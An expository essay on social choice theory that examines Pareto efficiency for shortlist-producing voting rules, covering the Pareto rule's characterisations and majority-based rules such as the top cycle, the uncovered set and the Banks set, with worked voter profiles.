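# Choosing a shortlist from ranked preferences: Pareto efficiency and its conflicts with other requirements

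## What does it mean to choose a list from a group's rankings?

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences or judgements into a collective decision. Its first big disagreement was between two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, over how to count votes when there are more than two candidates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the field grew rapidly in the twentieth century with the work of Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black.

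Many voting rules aim to pick a single winner, but groups often want a shortlist first. For example, a hiring panel ranks the applicants and names a few for interview, or a committee ranks a dozen proposals and sends some of them to a board. It seems obvious that the list should contain no option that everyone in the group ranks below the same alternative. This requirement is called Pareto efficiency, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. It is hard to combine with other requirements, such as keeping the list short or ensuring that voters gain nothing by misreporting their rankings.

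### Options, rankings and rules

An option is anything the group could list or choose. In *Models in Political Economy*, Osborne (2025) treats a country's choice of a national health policy and a group of friends' choice of a restaurant as instances of one problem. But he adds that the model leaves out power, class and wealth, which may be key to understanding the health policy.

Each voter ranks the options from best to worst. This ranking is complete (the voter compares every pair of options) and transitive (a voter who puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z). It has no ties, except where a result allows them. A profile consists of all the voters' rankings.

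A profile records the order of each voter's preferences but not their strength. A voter who slightly prefers her first choice to her second submits the same ranking as one who loves the first and hates the second. A profile also can't be used to compare one voter's gain with another's loss. Arrow thought such comparisons were meaningless, while Sen argued that a social planner may need them. Relying on rankings alone is easier to accept in voting, where they are often the most that anyone can collect.

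A list rule assigns a non-empty set of options to every possible profile. Researchers call such a rule a social choice correspondence or a set-valued social choice function, and they usually call the options alternatives or candidates. Four options allow 24 rankings, so three voters can produce 24 × 24 × 24 = 13,824 profiles, and for each profile the rule must return one of the 15 non-empty lists. This gives 15 to the power of 13,824 different list rules for three voters and four options, so theorists need some way to narrow the choice.

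### Three voters, four options

The following profile is small enough to work through by hand.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | a | b | d |
| Second | b | d | c |
| Third | d | c | a |
| Worst | c | a | b |

To compare two options, ignore the others and count how many voters put each one higher. An option beats another if more than half of the voters rank it higher. Four options make six pairs:

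| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | voters 1, 3 | voter 2 | a beats b, 2–1 |
| b and d | voters 1, 2 | voter 3 | b beats d, 2–1 |
| b and c | voters 1, 2 | voter 3 | b beats c, 2–1 |
| d and a | voters 2, 3 | voter 1 | d beats a, 2–1 |
| c and a | voters 2, 3 | voter 1 | c beats a, 2–1 |
| d and c | voters 1, 2, 3 | nobody | d beats c, 3–0 |

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option. This profile has none: a loses to c and d, b loses to a, c loses to b and d, and d loses to b. The reason is a majority cycle, in which a majority prefers a to b, a majority prefers b to d, and a majority prefers d to a. The majority's preferences are therefore not transitive, even though each voter's ranking is. Condorcet described this phenomenon in 1785, and removing c from the three rankings leaves his example: (a, b, d), (b, d, a) and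 (d, a, b).

Option c is directly below d in all three rankings, so every voter prefers d to c, but c does just as well as d against a and b. There is also a cycle that includes c, since a beats b, b beats d, d beats c, and c beats a.

Whichever single option this group picks, at least two of its three members prefer the same other option. This does not happen to every group. Black proved in 1948 that majority cycles cannot arise if the options can be arranged on a line so that each voter has a favourite point on it and likes options less the further they lie from that point in either direction. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite is then a Condorcet winner. No such line exists for a, b and d. One of them would have to be in the middle, and no voter would rank that option last of the three. But voter 1 ranks d last of these three, voter 2 ranks a last, and voter 3 ranks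 b last.

Even where a Condorcet winner exists, people may disagree about whether it should win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has an example with 21 voters and four options, here w, x, y and z:

| Number of voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 3 | w, x, y, z |
| 5 | w, y, x, z |
| 7 | x, z, y, w |
| 6 | y, x, z, w |

Three sensible-looking methods pick three different winners from this profile. Option y is the Condorcet winner because it beats every other option head to head, w by 13 to 8, x by 11 to 10 and z by 14 to 7. Plurality rule, which counts only first places, picks w, although 13 of the 21 voters rank w last. The Borda rule gives an option three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third. It picks x, with 44 points to y's 38.

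Plurality rule and the Borda rule are list rules, because either can end in a tie. At the three-voter profile, plurality rule returns {a, b, d}, because each has one first place. The Borda rule returns {d}, because d has six points, b has five, a has four and c has three.

### What happens to the options on the list

Suppose a rule returns the list {a, d}. Lainé, Lang and colleagues, in *Pareto-efficiency of ordinal multiwinner voting rules*, distinguish two ways to interpret it. On the conjunctive reading, the group gets both, so a and d take the two free seats on the board. On the disjunctive reading, the group will end up with only one of them, and a further step must decide which.

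Committee elections fall under the conjunctive reading. The rule takes a profile and a number k, and returns committees with k members. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) points out that one could, in principle, treat each possible committee as an option and ask the voters to rank committees. This is manageable with two seats and four candidates, which give six committees, but not with five seats and twenty candidates, which give 15,504.

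Shortlists and ties both fall under the disjunctive reading. In *On the rule of k names*, Barberà and Coelho (2007) study an old institution of this type, in which a committee votes to put k names on a list and one person from outside the committee appoints someone from it. Many countries still use versions of this rule. *How to choose a non-controversial list with k names* (2007) examines six voting procedures that institutions around the world use to draw up the list.

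An outside official is only one way to make the final choice. *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* (Brandt and Lederer, 2021) gives several other examples from the United States. Some states settle tied elections by lottery. The Vice President, who presides over the Senate, breaks ties there. If no presidential candidate wins a majority in the Electoral College, the House of Representatives chooses among the top three.

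This last step can matter more than the list. With the list {a, b, d} from the three-voter example, a fair lottery gives each option one chance in three, and a chairperson will presumably pick a personal favourite. The three voters could instead hold a majority vote between two of the options, then another between the winner and the remaining option. If the first vote is between b and d, b wins and then loses to a. If it is between a and b, a wins and then loses to d. If it is between a and d, d wins and then loses to b. In each case the option left out of the first vote wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the outcome.

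Discussion is a different kind of last step, because it can change the rankings. Some theorists have suggested that talking a matter through leads people to see it along one shared dimension, in which case the cycles would disappear. Deliberative opinion polls, in which researchers record participants' preferences before and after discussion, have given results consistent with this, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says more empirical work is needed.

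Which requirements make sense for a rule depends on what the list is for. Lainé and colleagues give an example with four voters and the options a, b, x and y. Two of the voters put a first and b third, and the other two put b first and a third. Within each pair, one voter has x second and y last, while the other has y second and x last. No option has an alternative that all four voters prefer, so if the group will end up with a single option, nobody can object to x or y on that ground. But if the group is filling two seats, {x, y} is plainly a bad choice, because it gives every voter their second and fourth choices, while {a, b} would give every voter their first and third.

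Which list a voter prefers also depends on how the list will be used. Someone who ranks a above b may be glad to see b join a on a two-person board, but would rather have a alone if a lottery will pick one name from the list. Most of the work on whether voters can gain by misreporting their rankings uses comparisons suited to lotteries. Lainé and colleagues don't use these comparisons for committees because they make little or no sense there.

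### Axioms and theorems

An axiom in this field is a precise requirement that a rule either satisfies or does not. Axioms need not be self-evident, and theorists often argue about them. Two of the least controversial concern equal treatment. Anonymity requires that the result not depend on which voter submitted which ranking, so if two voters swap ballots, the result stays the same. Neutrality requires that the result not depend on the names of the options, so if a and b trade places in every ranking, they trade places in the result.

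A characterisation is a proof that one rule, or one family of rules, is the only one that satisfies certain axioms. The standard example is Kenneth May's 1952 theorem, which shows that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that works for every profile, is anonymous and neutral, and responds positively to votes. Responding positively means that extra support never hurts an option and always breaks a tie in its favour. Any other rule for two options violates at least one of these conditions. For example, requiring a two-thirds majority to change the status quo violates neutrality.

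An impossibility theorem is a proof that no rule satisfies all of a certain set of axioms. Every rule therefore breaks at least one of them at some profile, but that profile may be rare.

Theorists consider lists because no rule that always names a single winner can treat all voters equally (anonymity) and all options equally (neutrality). Suppose there are two options, and half the voters prefer a while the other half prefer b. If a is the sole winner, then by neutrality, swapping a and b in every ranking must make b the sole winner. But the swap produces the same rankings, only submitted by different people, so by anonymity the result cannot change. The same argument rules out b as the sole winner, so the only result that satisfies both requirements is the list {a, b}.

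The best-known impossibility theorem is Arrow's, from 1951. Arrow considered rules that turn every profile into one transitive ranking for the whole group. He required that the group rank x above y whenever every voter does, and that its ranking of x and y depend only on how the voters rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). He proved that with three or more options, only a dictatorship meets these requirements, meaning that one fixed voter's preferences always prevail. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) restates these conditions for rules that pick a set from whatever options are available.

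In papers published in 1973 and 1975, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite studied rules that always choose a single winner. They proved that if at least three options can win, every such rule except a dictatorship has some profile at which a voter can get a winner she prefers by submitting a false ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on social choice gives an example with fifteen voters using the Borda rule. Option z defeats x by 52 points to 51, but a single voter who prefers x to z can reverse the result by moving x up to first place and z down to last.

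Critics soon objected to the assumption that there is always a single winner. Peter Gärdenfors called it "a rather restrictive and unnatural assumption" in 1976, and Jerry Kelly called it unreasonable a year later. *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness* (2010) cites half a dozen other authors or teams who agree. According to *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026), this objection led theorists to study rules that return sets. Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer remark in *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions* (2021) that the situation is less clear for these rules than for rules that return a single winner.

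Dropping the premise does open a way out, but its crudest form is worthless. A rule that lists every option at every profile is anonymous and neutral, and no voter can gain from a false ranking, because no ranking has any effect. With the three voters above, that rule would list c, although all three prefer d.

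## What does Pareto efficiency require of a list?

Pareto efficiency requires a list to leave out options like c in the three-voter example. It requires nothing else.

### Dominance, with and without ties

If the rankings have no ties, option x Pareto dominates option y when every voter ranks x above y. In the three-voter example, a beats b by two votes to one but does not dominate it, because voter 2 ranks b first.

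Ties are hard to avoid in practice. Brandt and colleagues point out that a voter who cares strongly about the environment may find all parties that deny climate change equally unacceptable, and that strictly ranking 20 options is difficult for anyone. When ties are allowed, the condition has two versions, which Duddy and Piggins (2020) state for list rules in *A Foundation for Pareto Optimality*. Weak Pareto optimality keeps y off the list if every voter strictly prefers x to y. Strong Pareto optimality keeps y off if no voter prefers y to x and at least one voter prefers x to y. If two voters are indifferent between x and y and a third prefers x, only the strong version excludes y.

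The weak version excludes nothing if just one voter is indifferent between all the options, even when all the others agree. Both papers use the strong version to define which options are Pareto optimal.

Dominance is transitive because each voter's ranking is, so if x dominates y and y dominates z, then x dominates z. Repeatedly moving from a dominated option to one that dominates it always ends at an undominated option. So every profile has at least one undominated option, and every dominated option is dominated by an undominated one.

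### Leaving out and putting in

A list is efficient if it contains no dominated option, even if it leaves out some undominated ones. The Borda rule always returns an efficient list, because if every voter ranks x above y, then x gets more points than y from each of them. But it often leaves out undominated options. The rule that lists everything includes all the undominated options, but its lists are often inefficient. The Pareto rule lists exactly the undominated options, so it is the only rule that always returns an efficient list and never leaves out an undominated option.

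In the three-voter example, d dominates c. Nothing dominates a, b or d, because each is some voter's favourite, so the Pareto rule returns {a, b, d}. Of the 15 possible lists, only the seven without c are efficient.

The Pareto list contains every voter's favourite, but it can also contain other options. Duddy and Piggins give an example with two voters, whose rankings are (x, y, z) and (z, y, x). The favourites are x and z, but y is also undominated, because voter 1 prefers it to z and voter 2 prefers it to x. A rule that lists only favourites leaves out y, the obvious compromise.

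### Why exclude dominated options?

Replacing c with d goes against nobody's preference. Arrow thought that a group should prefer one option to another whenever all its members do, and that one could dispute this only "on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want".

Judging efficiency also requires no information about how strongly anyone feels. Suppose we could measure each voter's satisfaction with each option and add up the numbers, giving every voter some positive weight. Whatever the numbers and weights, d would have a higher total than c, because each voter contributes more to d's total. *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen, 1999) describes how this made the criterion attractive to economists. Utilitarian economists had judged policies by total utility, but in the 1930s Lionel Robbins and others persuaded the profession that comparing one person's utility with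 another's had no scientific basis. From the 1940s, the "new welfare economics" relied on the Pareto criterion alone.

The same thought experiment gives some support to listing every undominated option. A group that knows only the rankings, and wants the option with the highest total satisfaction, can't rule any of them out. In the two-voter example, if voter 1's satisfaction with x, y and z is 10, 9 and 0, and voter 2's is 0, 9 and 10, then y has a total of 18 and the others have 10 each. Any undominated option can have the highest total in this way, if each voter is nearly indifferent between it and the options they rank higher, and much less satisfied with anything they rank lower.

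### What efficiency leaves open

Efficiency is a weak requirement partly because it has nothing to do with fairness. If 99 voters rank z last and one voter ranks it first, the list {z} is efficient. A dictator who always gets their favourite produces an efficient list at every profile. Giving a whole cake to one of three people is efficient if each cares only about the size of their own slice, because any other division would leave the recipient with less. Sen complains that the Pareto criterion "takes no interest whatever in distributional issues".

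The criterion can also conflict with personal liberty, as Sen (1970) first showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*. Suppose Ann and Ben have one free place on a parachute jump. Ann would most like nobody to jump, but she would rather jump herself than let Ben do it. Ben would most like Ann to jump, but he would rather jump himself than waste the place. If Ann decides between jumping herself and nobody jumping, her choice rules out Ann jumping. If Ben decides between jumping himself and nobody jumping, his choice rules out nobody jumping. Efficiency rules out Ben jumping, because both prefer Ann to jump, so the list is empty.

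The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) connects the Pareto condition with what Sen called welfarism, the view that only people's welfare matters in judging outcomes. In a framework of rankings, welfarism means that rights, equality and people's motives count only if they affect the rankings. For example, if every member of a hiring panel ranks one applicant below another out of prejudice, an efficient shortlist excludes that applicant.

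These objections matter less when the options are nobody's private business and the members have decent reasons for their rankings. Even then, a group that is still discussing may want to keep a dominated option, since its members could change their minds, and a group filling several seats needs a condition that compares whole committees. But when the rankings are settled and the group will make a single final choice, the case for leaving out dominated options is strong.

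### Conditions that only the Pareto rule meets

The case for listing every undominated option is weaker. One way to examine it is to look for a set of simpler conditions that only the Pareto rule satisfies. Jerry Kelly, who had objected to single-winner rules in 1977, found such a set four decades later. Kelly (2019), in *Characterization of the Pareto Social Choice Correspondence*, assumes strict rankings and proves that with four or more options, the Pareto rule is the only list rule that satisfies the following:

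- The Pareto condition: the list contains no dominated option.
- Tops-in: the list contains every option that some voter ranks first.
- Balancedness: if one voter ranks x immediately above y, another ranks y immediately above x, and both of them swap the two, the list does not change.
- Strong stability: if a voter moves a listed option x down one place, so that it is just below y, the list either stays the same, loses x or gains y. It can't both lose x and gain y, and no other option can join or leave.

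With only two options, the Pareto condition and tops-in together determine the list. If all voters prefer the same option, the Pareto condition excludes the other. Otherwise, each option is someone's favourite, and tops-in puts both on the list.

With three options, listing the voters' favourites also satisfies both conditions, so Kelly needs balancedness. Kelly and Qi (2018) introduce this condition in *Balancedness of Social Choice Correspondences* and see it as a requirement of equal treatment. One voter's move in favour of x should cancel out another's move against it, even if one move is at the top of a ranking and the other at the bottom. The Borda rule satisfies balancedness, and plurality rule does not. In the two-voter example, voter 1 has x just above y and voter 2 has y just above x. If both swap them, the rankings become (y, x, z) and (z, x, y). Now y is voter 1's favourite, so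 tops-in puts it on the list. Balancedness requires the same list before and after the swaps, so y must already have been on it.

With four options, balancedness has no effect at some profiles, because no two voters rank the same two neighbouring options in opposite order. Kelly's example has the rankings (x, y, z, w), (y, w, x, z) and (z, w, x, y). Option w is nobody's favourite, but it is undominated. A rule that leaves out w at this profile and follows the Pareto rule everywhere else satisfies the Pareto condition, tops-in and balancedness. Making the same exception at every profile that differs only in the names of voters and options gives a rule that is also anonymous and neutral. But if voter 1 swaps x and y, w joins the list even though the swap did not involve w, which strong stability forbids.

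The Pareto rule never behaves this way. When a voter moves x below y, only the comparison between those two options changes. So x can leave the list only if everyone now prefers y to x, and y can join only if everyone used to prefer x to y. Both can't be true, since only one voter changed their ranking.

Kelly argues that using the Pareto condition to characterise the Pareto rule is not circular, because the condition is very weak and many other rules satisfy it. The characterisation also needs the condition, since the rule that lists every option meets the other three. Even a rule that departs only slightly from the Pareto rule can meet those three. Kelly's example follows the Pareto rule unless all voters submit the same ranking, in which case it lists their top two options. If all three voters submitted (a, b, d, c), it would return {a, b}, although everyone prefers a to b. This rule is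 also anonymous and neutral.

Kelly considers the Pareto rule undesirable, if only because its lists are often too long, and infers from the theorem that some of its conditions must be undesirable too. Tops-in is a likely candidate, because it lets one voter force onto the list an option that everyone else ranks last. Brandt and colleagues call a voter who can always get a favourite onto the list a nominator, and consider this much individual influence often undesirable.

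Strong stability is also hard to accept for a group that wants a decisive rule. Suppose two of three voters rank x first and y second, and the third ranks y first and x second. The Borda rule picks x. If one of the first two voters swaps x and y, the rule picks y. The list has lost x and gained y at once, which violates strong stability. But a majority now prefers y, so the new result seems reasonable.

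### Another route to the same rule

Duddy and Piggins characterise the Pareto rule differently, and their result allows ties. Their main condition, P-independence, requires that if an option x is missing from the list, some option y on the list blocks it. That is, x stays off the list as long as no voter changes how they compare x with y, however the other comparisons change. In the three-voter example, d blocks c. Duddy and Piggins prove that only the Pareto rule satisfies P-independence, strong Pareto optimality, anonymity and twinning, which requires that if everyone is indifferent between two options, the list contains both or neither.

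The proof first shows that each voter can force an option onto the list by ranking it alone at the top. Suppose the rule left out an undominated option x because y blocked it. If some voter prefers x to y, that voter could move x alone to the top without changing anyone's comparison of x with y. Option x would then have to be on the list because of that voter's ranking, and off it because y still blocks it, which is a contradiction. If no voter prefers x to y, every voter must be indifferent between them, since x is undominated. Twinning then forbids listing y without x.

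P-independence is a strong condition, and the Borda rule violates it. A slightly stronger condition would require every option on the list to block every missing option. Only dictatorships satisfy both that condition and weak Pareto optimality. This result is a version of Arrow's theorem for lists.

Sen had proved a related result in 1969 for rules that compare options instead of listing them. His Pareto extension rule puts one option above another if the first dominates the second, and ties them if neither dominates the other. In the three-voter example, a ties with both c and d, but d is above c. Ties are therefore not transitive, so the result is not the kind of group ranking that Arrow required.

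### The price of unanimity

The Pareto rule is anonymous and neutral, since whether one option dominates another does not depend on who the voters are or what the options are called. Its weakness is that any disagreement about two options, however lopsided, prevents it from choosing between them. If voter 3 in the example swapped d and c, the list would grow from three options to all four. If 999 voters submit the ranking (a, b, d, c) and one submits the reverse, the rule lists all four options, just as it would if the voters were evenly split between the two rankings. The average length of the list depends on the number of voters and options and on how similar the rankings are, but one voter can always make the list include every option by submitting the reverse of another voter's ranking.

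One of Kelly's examples is an attractive alternative for groups with more voters than options. It removes every dominated option and every option that all voters but one rank below the same other option. In the example with 999 like-minded voters, it returns {a}. It is anonymous, neutral and efficient, and it satisfies balancedness and strong stability. It violates only tops-in, so a lone voter's favourite is no longer guaranteed a place on the list.

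By Kelly's theorem, when there are at least four options, any efficient rule that sometimes lists fewer options than the Pareto rule must give up at least one of tops-in, balancedness and strong stability. Many groups would gladly accept that loss. Can such a rule keep the properties they care about more, such as majority support for the listed options or protection against strategic ranking?

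## Which majority-based lists can include an option that everyone ranks below another?

Majority-based rules can give shorter lists than the Pareto rule. They use only which option beats which, ignoring how large each majority was and who belonged to it. When 999 voters submit (a, b, d, c) and one submits the reverse, a beats every other option, and all the rules below return {a}. Some majority-based rules always leave out dominated options, but the simplest can include them, even though a dominated option loses by majority to the option everyone prefers to it.

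### The top cycle

The top cycle is the smallest non-empty set of options in which every member beats every option outside the set. If there is a Condorcet winner, the top cycle contains only that option. Otherwise it is larger. The top cycle always exists because the set of all options meets the condition, with nothing outside it to beat, and of any two sets that meet the condition, one contains the other. If neither did, an option x found only in the first set and an option y found only in the second would have to beat each other, which is impossible. Brandt and Lederer note that several people reinvented the top cycle, which is also called the Good set, Smith set and GETCHA.

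The search for the top cycle starts with an option that has the most wins, adds every option that beats one already included, and repeats until there are none left to add. In the three-voter example, b has two wins. Option a beats b, so it is added, and then c and d are added because they beat a. The top cycle is {a, b, c, d}, which includes c even though all three voters prefer d to c.

When there are no ties, an option belongs to the top cycle exactly when a chain of majority wins leads from it to every other option. In the chain from c to d, c beats a, a beats b, and b beats d. Anyone who controls the order of voting can make c win by holding these votes in reverse. First b defeats d, then a defeats b, and finally c defeats a, each by 2–1. The group ends up with c, even though every member prefers d, which was rejected in the first vote.

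This could result from short-sighted voting. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein discuss far-sighted voting in *Tournament Solutions*. The procedure above is an amendment agenda, which is typical of common-law countries. A far-sighted voter 1 would change the outcome by supporting b at the second vote. Voter 1 prefers a to b, but a would go on to lose to c, voter 1's last choice. With voter 1's support, b wins that round and then beats c.

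But foresight does not always help. In many civil-law countries, assemblies accept or reject the options one at a time. Suppose the group votes on c, then a, then b, and adopts d if it rejects all three. At the third vote the group would accept b, because b beats d. At the second vote it would therefore accept a, because a beats b. So rejecting c leads to a. Voters 2 and 3 prefer c to a, so they accept c at the first vote, even though everyone foresees the later votes and prefers d to c. With far-sighted voters, the options that can win under some voting order are exactly the members of the top cycle.

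### The uncovered set

One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. The uncovered set contains the options that no other option covers. Peter Fishburn (1977) and Nicholas Miller (1980) proposed it independently, and the idea goes back to Donald Gillies's work on game theory in the 1950s.

| Option | Beats | Loses to | Covered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | c, d | nothing |
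| b | c, d | a | nothing |
| c | a | b, d | d |
| d | a, c | b | nothing |

Option d covers c, because d beats c and also beats a, the only option that c beats. Nothing covers a, b or d, so the uncovered set is {a, b, d}, the same list that the Pareto rule returns.

Without ties, an uncovered option can reach every other option in at most two steps, meaning that it either beats the other option or beats something that does. Option c needs three steps to reach d, so it is covered.

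The uncovered set never contains a dominated option. Suppose every voter ranks y above x, so y beats x. If x beats some third option z, then a majority ranks x above z. Everyone in that majority also ranks y above z, so y beats z too, and therefore y covers x. An option can be covered without being dominated, because covering requires only majorities while dominance requires unanimity.

The same reasoning shows that Copeland's rule, which picks the options with the most wins, is efficient. If y covers x, then y has all of x's wins plus the win over x. In the example, Copeland's rule returns {b, d}.

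### Why no majority-based rule can safely list more

The uncovered set is the longest list that a majority-based rule can return without ever including a dominated option. A majority-based rule that lists a covered option at any profile also lists a dominated option at some profile. Brandt and colleagues credit this theorem to Felix Brandt and Christian Geist, who proved it in 2014.

To see why, suppose voter 3 swaps d and c and submits (c, d, a, b). Now c is voter 3's favourite, so nothing dominates it. But d still beats c, by 2–1 instead of 3–0, and all the other comparisons stay the same. A majority-based rule therefore gives the same list for both profiles. In the original profile everyone prefers d to c, so an efficient rule must leave c out. An efficient majority-based rule must then leave c out in the new profile too, even though c is voter 3's favourite.

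The general proof shows that, for any record of majorities, one can invent voters who produce exactly that record and who, for each covered option, all rank the same uncovered option above it. The proof builds on a method that David McGarvey published in 1953. To make x beat y without affecting any other comparison, McGarvey adds two voters. One ranks x first, y second and then everything else. The other ranks everything else in the reverse order, then x, then y. Both rank x above y, and they cancel out on every other pair. Adding one such pair of voters for each majority win reproduces any record.

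The proof of the theorem adds a requirement, which is that every invented voter must also rank each covered option below an uncovered option that covers it. In the example, everyone must rank d above c. Four pairs of voters are enough:

| Pair | One voter | The other voter | They agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (a, b, d, c) | (d, c, b, a) | d above c |
| 2 | (a, b, d, c) | (d, c, a, b) | d above c, a above b |
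| 3 | (b, d, c, a) | (a, b, d, c) | d above c, b above d, b above c |
| 4 | (d, c, a, b) | (b, d, c, a) | d above c, d above a, c above a |

Among these eight voters, d beats c by 8–0, so c is dominated. Each of the other five wins is 5–3, and the record is the same as before.

Requiring every voter to rank d above c also forces other rankings. In the third pair, both voters rank b above d, so they must also rank b above c. This would be a problem if c were supposed to beat b. But because d covers c, everything that beats d also beats c, and d beats everything that c beats. The forced rankings therefore only strengthen majorities that the profile is already supposed to have. If nothing covers an option, this guarantee fails, and no profile with the given majorities has every voter ranking that option below the same alternative.

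The theorem assumes that the rule must work for any number of voters, and it can fail if the number is fixed. A computer search found a majority record that three voters can produce, in which one option covers another. At least five voters are needed to produce the same record with some option dominating the covered one. A rule for exactly three voters could therefore list the covered option and still be efficient. This exception is of little use to a group whose size changes.

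### What ties do to covering

Two options can tie if the number of voters is even or if some voters are indifferent. Without ties, "x beats everything that y beats" and "everything that beats x also beats y" are equivalent. With ties, one can hold without the other, and the literature contains a confusing number of definitions of covering. Miller's *Alternate Definitions of the Covering Relation* (2006) lists ten.

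The three most important versions of covering all require x to beat y for x to cover y. Gillies's version also requires that everything that beats x beats y. Bordes's version instead requires that x beats everything y beats. McKelvey's version requires both. It is the strictest, so it removes the fewest options, and its uncovered set contains the other two. Miller considers McKelvey's version the most authoritative. The theorem holds for this version even when there are ties, so its uncovered set is always efficient, and so are the Gillies and Bordes sets, because they lie inside it.

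The choice of definition can change the list a lot. *Uncovered Sets* (Duggan 2011) gives an example with six options in which the Gillies set contains three and the Bordes set contains the other three. In a result by Elizabeth Penn that Miller cites, players divide a dollar by majority vote and each cares only about their own share. The Gillies and McKelvey sets both contain every efficient division, while the Bordes set contains only the efficient divisions that give something to more than half of the players.

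A definition of covering that is too strict can also let in an option that everyone ranks below another. Under Duggan's "deep" covering, x covers y only if every option that beats or ties x also beats y. Suppose two voters submit (x, y, z) and two submit (z, x, y). All four prefer x to y, but z ties with both, so x does not deeply cover y, and the deep uncovered set contains y. McKelvey's uncovered set is {x, z}.

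The deep uncovered set contains every option that is uncovered under at least one way of breaking the ties. It doesn't guarantee efficiency, though it seems like a cautious way to handle ties. If everyone ranks x above y and z ties with both, breaking the ties so that z beats x and y beats z creates a cycle. In that cycle y is uncovered, so the set includes it.

When voters can be indifferent, the answer also depends on how "beats" is defined. Suppose four of five voters are indifferent between x and y, and the fifth prefers x. If beating y requires the support of more than half of all voters, the two options tie and y stays uncovered, although x dominates y in the strong sense that allows for indifference. If it only requires more supporters than y has, x wins 1–0 and covers y. McKelvey's uncovered set satisfies strong Pareto optimality only under the second definition.

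### Shorter lists inside the uncovered set

A covered option can be the only reason another option is uncovered. Suppose we add a fifth option, e, to the variant in which voter 3 likes c best, so that the rankings are (a, b, e, d, c), (b, d, c, a, e) and (c, e, d, a, b). Option e beats d and loses to everything else. Since b also beats d, b covers e. But d no longer covers c, because c beats e and d does not. The uncovered set is now {a, b, c, d}, and c is in it only because we added e, which is not in the set.

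The minimal covering set removes options like this. It is the smallest list that meets two conditions: no option covers another when the group considers only the options on the list, and if any other option were added, some member would cover it. Bhaskar Dutta proved in 1988 that there is exactly one such smallest list when there are no ties. In the five-option example, it is {a, b, d}.

The bipartisan set comes from a game in which two parties each secretly choose an option as their platform, and the party whose option beats the other's wins. In the original example, a party that always chose the same option would lose to an opponent who expected it. The best strategy is to choose a, b or d with a probability of one third each, which wins two times out of three against an opponent who chooses c. The bipartisan set contains the options that the best strategy uses, here a, b and d. When there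 are no ties, each record of majorities has exactly one best strategy. The best strategy never uses a covered option, because the option that covers it never does worse and sometimes does better.

The Banks set, named after Jeffrey Banks, contains the top option of every chain that cannot be extended. A chain is a set of options that majorities rank without a cycle. In the original example, d tops the chain d, c, a, and b tops the chain b, d, c. Option a tops the chain a, b, since adding either of the others would create a cycle. Option c beats only a, and the chain c, a can be extended by adding d at the top, so c is not in the Banks set. The Banks set contains exactly the options that can win under an amendment agenda when voters look ahead, which is why voter 1 could stop c.

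Computing the whole Banks set is hard when there are many options, because the number of chains can grow exponentially. A single member is easy to find by going through the options in any order and keeping each one that beats everything kept so far. The last one kept is in the Banks set. In the example, alphabetical order keeps a, then c, then d, so d is a member.

When there are no ties, the bipartisan set lies inside the minimal covering set, and both the minimal covering set and the Banks set lie inside the uncovered set. All three rules are therefore efficient. The Banks set and the minimal covering set always share at least one option, but neither has to contain the other.

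With ties, two of the three lists remain efficient. There is still exactly one minimal covering set under McKelvey's definition of covering. The game between the parties can have several best strategies, and the essential set, which replaces the bipartisan set, contains every option that at least one of those strategies uses. Duggan reports that the essential set lies inside the minimal covering set, which lies inside McKelvey's uncovered set, so neither can include an option that everyone ranks below another.

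Duggan studies four versions of the Banks set, which differ in what counts as a chain, and two of them can list a dominated option. If a chain must be a ranking without ties, the result lies inside the Bordes set. If a chain only has to be free of cycles, the result lies inside the Gillies set. Both of these versions are efficient. The third version allows any ranking with ties, and it lists a dominated option in the example with four voters. There, y and z tie and so form a chain. Adding x would break the ranking, since x ties z and z ties y, but x beats y. The chain therefore can't be extended, and the rule lists y, which is at the top, although everyone prefers x. The fourth version can also list a dominated option, and Duggan places it only inside the deep uncovered set.

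### Removing the dominated options first

A more direct way to make the top cycle efficient is to delete every dominated option and then find the top cycle of the rest. Brandt and Lederer trace this rule to a 1979 paper by Bordes. In the original example, it deletes c and returns {a, b, d}. In the variant where c is voter 3's favourite, it deletes nothing and returns all four options. The rule can therefore list covered options and still be efficient, which no majority-based rule can do.

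It manages this by using information that majority-based rules ignore. The two profiles have the same majorities, so a group needs to know whether the preference for d over c was unanimous. Even the margins are not enough. Suppose two more voters join the original three, with the rankings (a, b, c, d) and (d, c, b, a). These rankings are opposites, so every margin stays the same, including d's three-vote lead over c. But the count is now 4–1, so c is no longer dominated. The full rankings are enough to tell whether an option is dominated, and so are the numbers of voters on each side of every comparison.

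The result can depend on whether the group deletes dominated options before or after finding the top cycle. Add an option f to the original example, so that the rankings are (a, b, d, f, c), (b, d, c, a, f) and (f, d, c, a, b). Option f beats only c. If the group deletes c first, f loses to every remaining option, and the result is {a, b, d}. If it finds the top cycle first, all five options are in it, because f beats c, c beats a, a beats b, b beats d, and d beats f. Deleting c then leaves {a, b, d, f}, which includes f only because it beat c, an option everyone ranks below d. Brandt and Lederer add that deleting dominated options first, but not afterwards, preserves the top cycle's protection against strategic ranking.

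### Is the top cycle good enough as it is?

Brandt and Lederer say the main disadvantage of the top cycle is that it can include dominated options. They consider this tolerable, partly because it rarely happens in practice and partly because the top cycle is simple. It extends the idea of a Condorcet winner from one option to a set in the most obvious way, and it is easy to compute.

The top cycle also stays the same if options outside it are withdrawn or if voters change how they rank those options against each other, because every member beats every option outside. The uncovered set lacks this stability. In the example with option e, withdrawing e removes c from the uncovered set, even though e was not in it.

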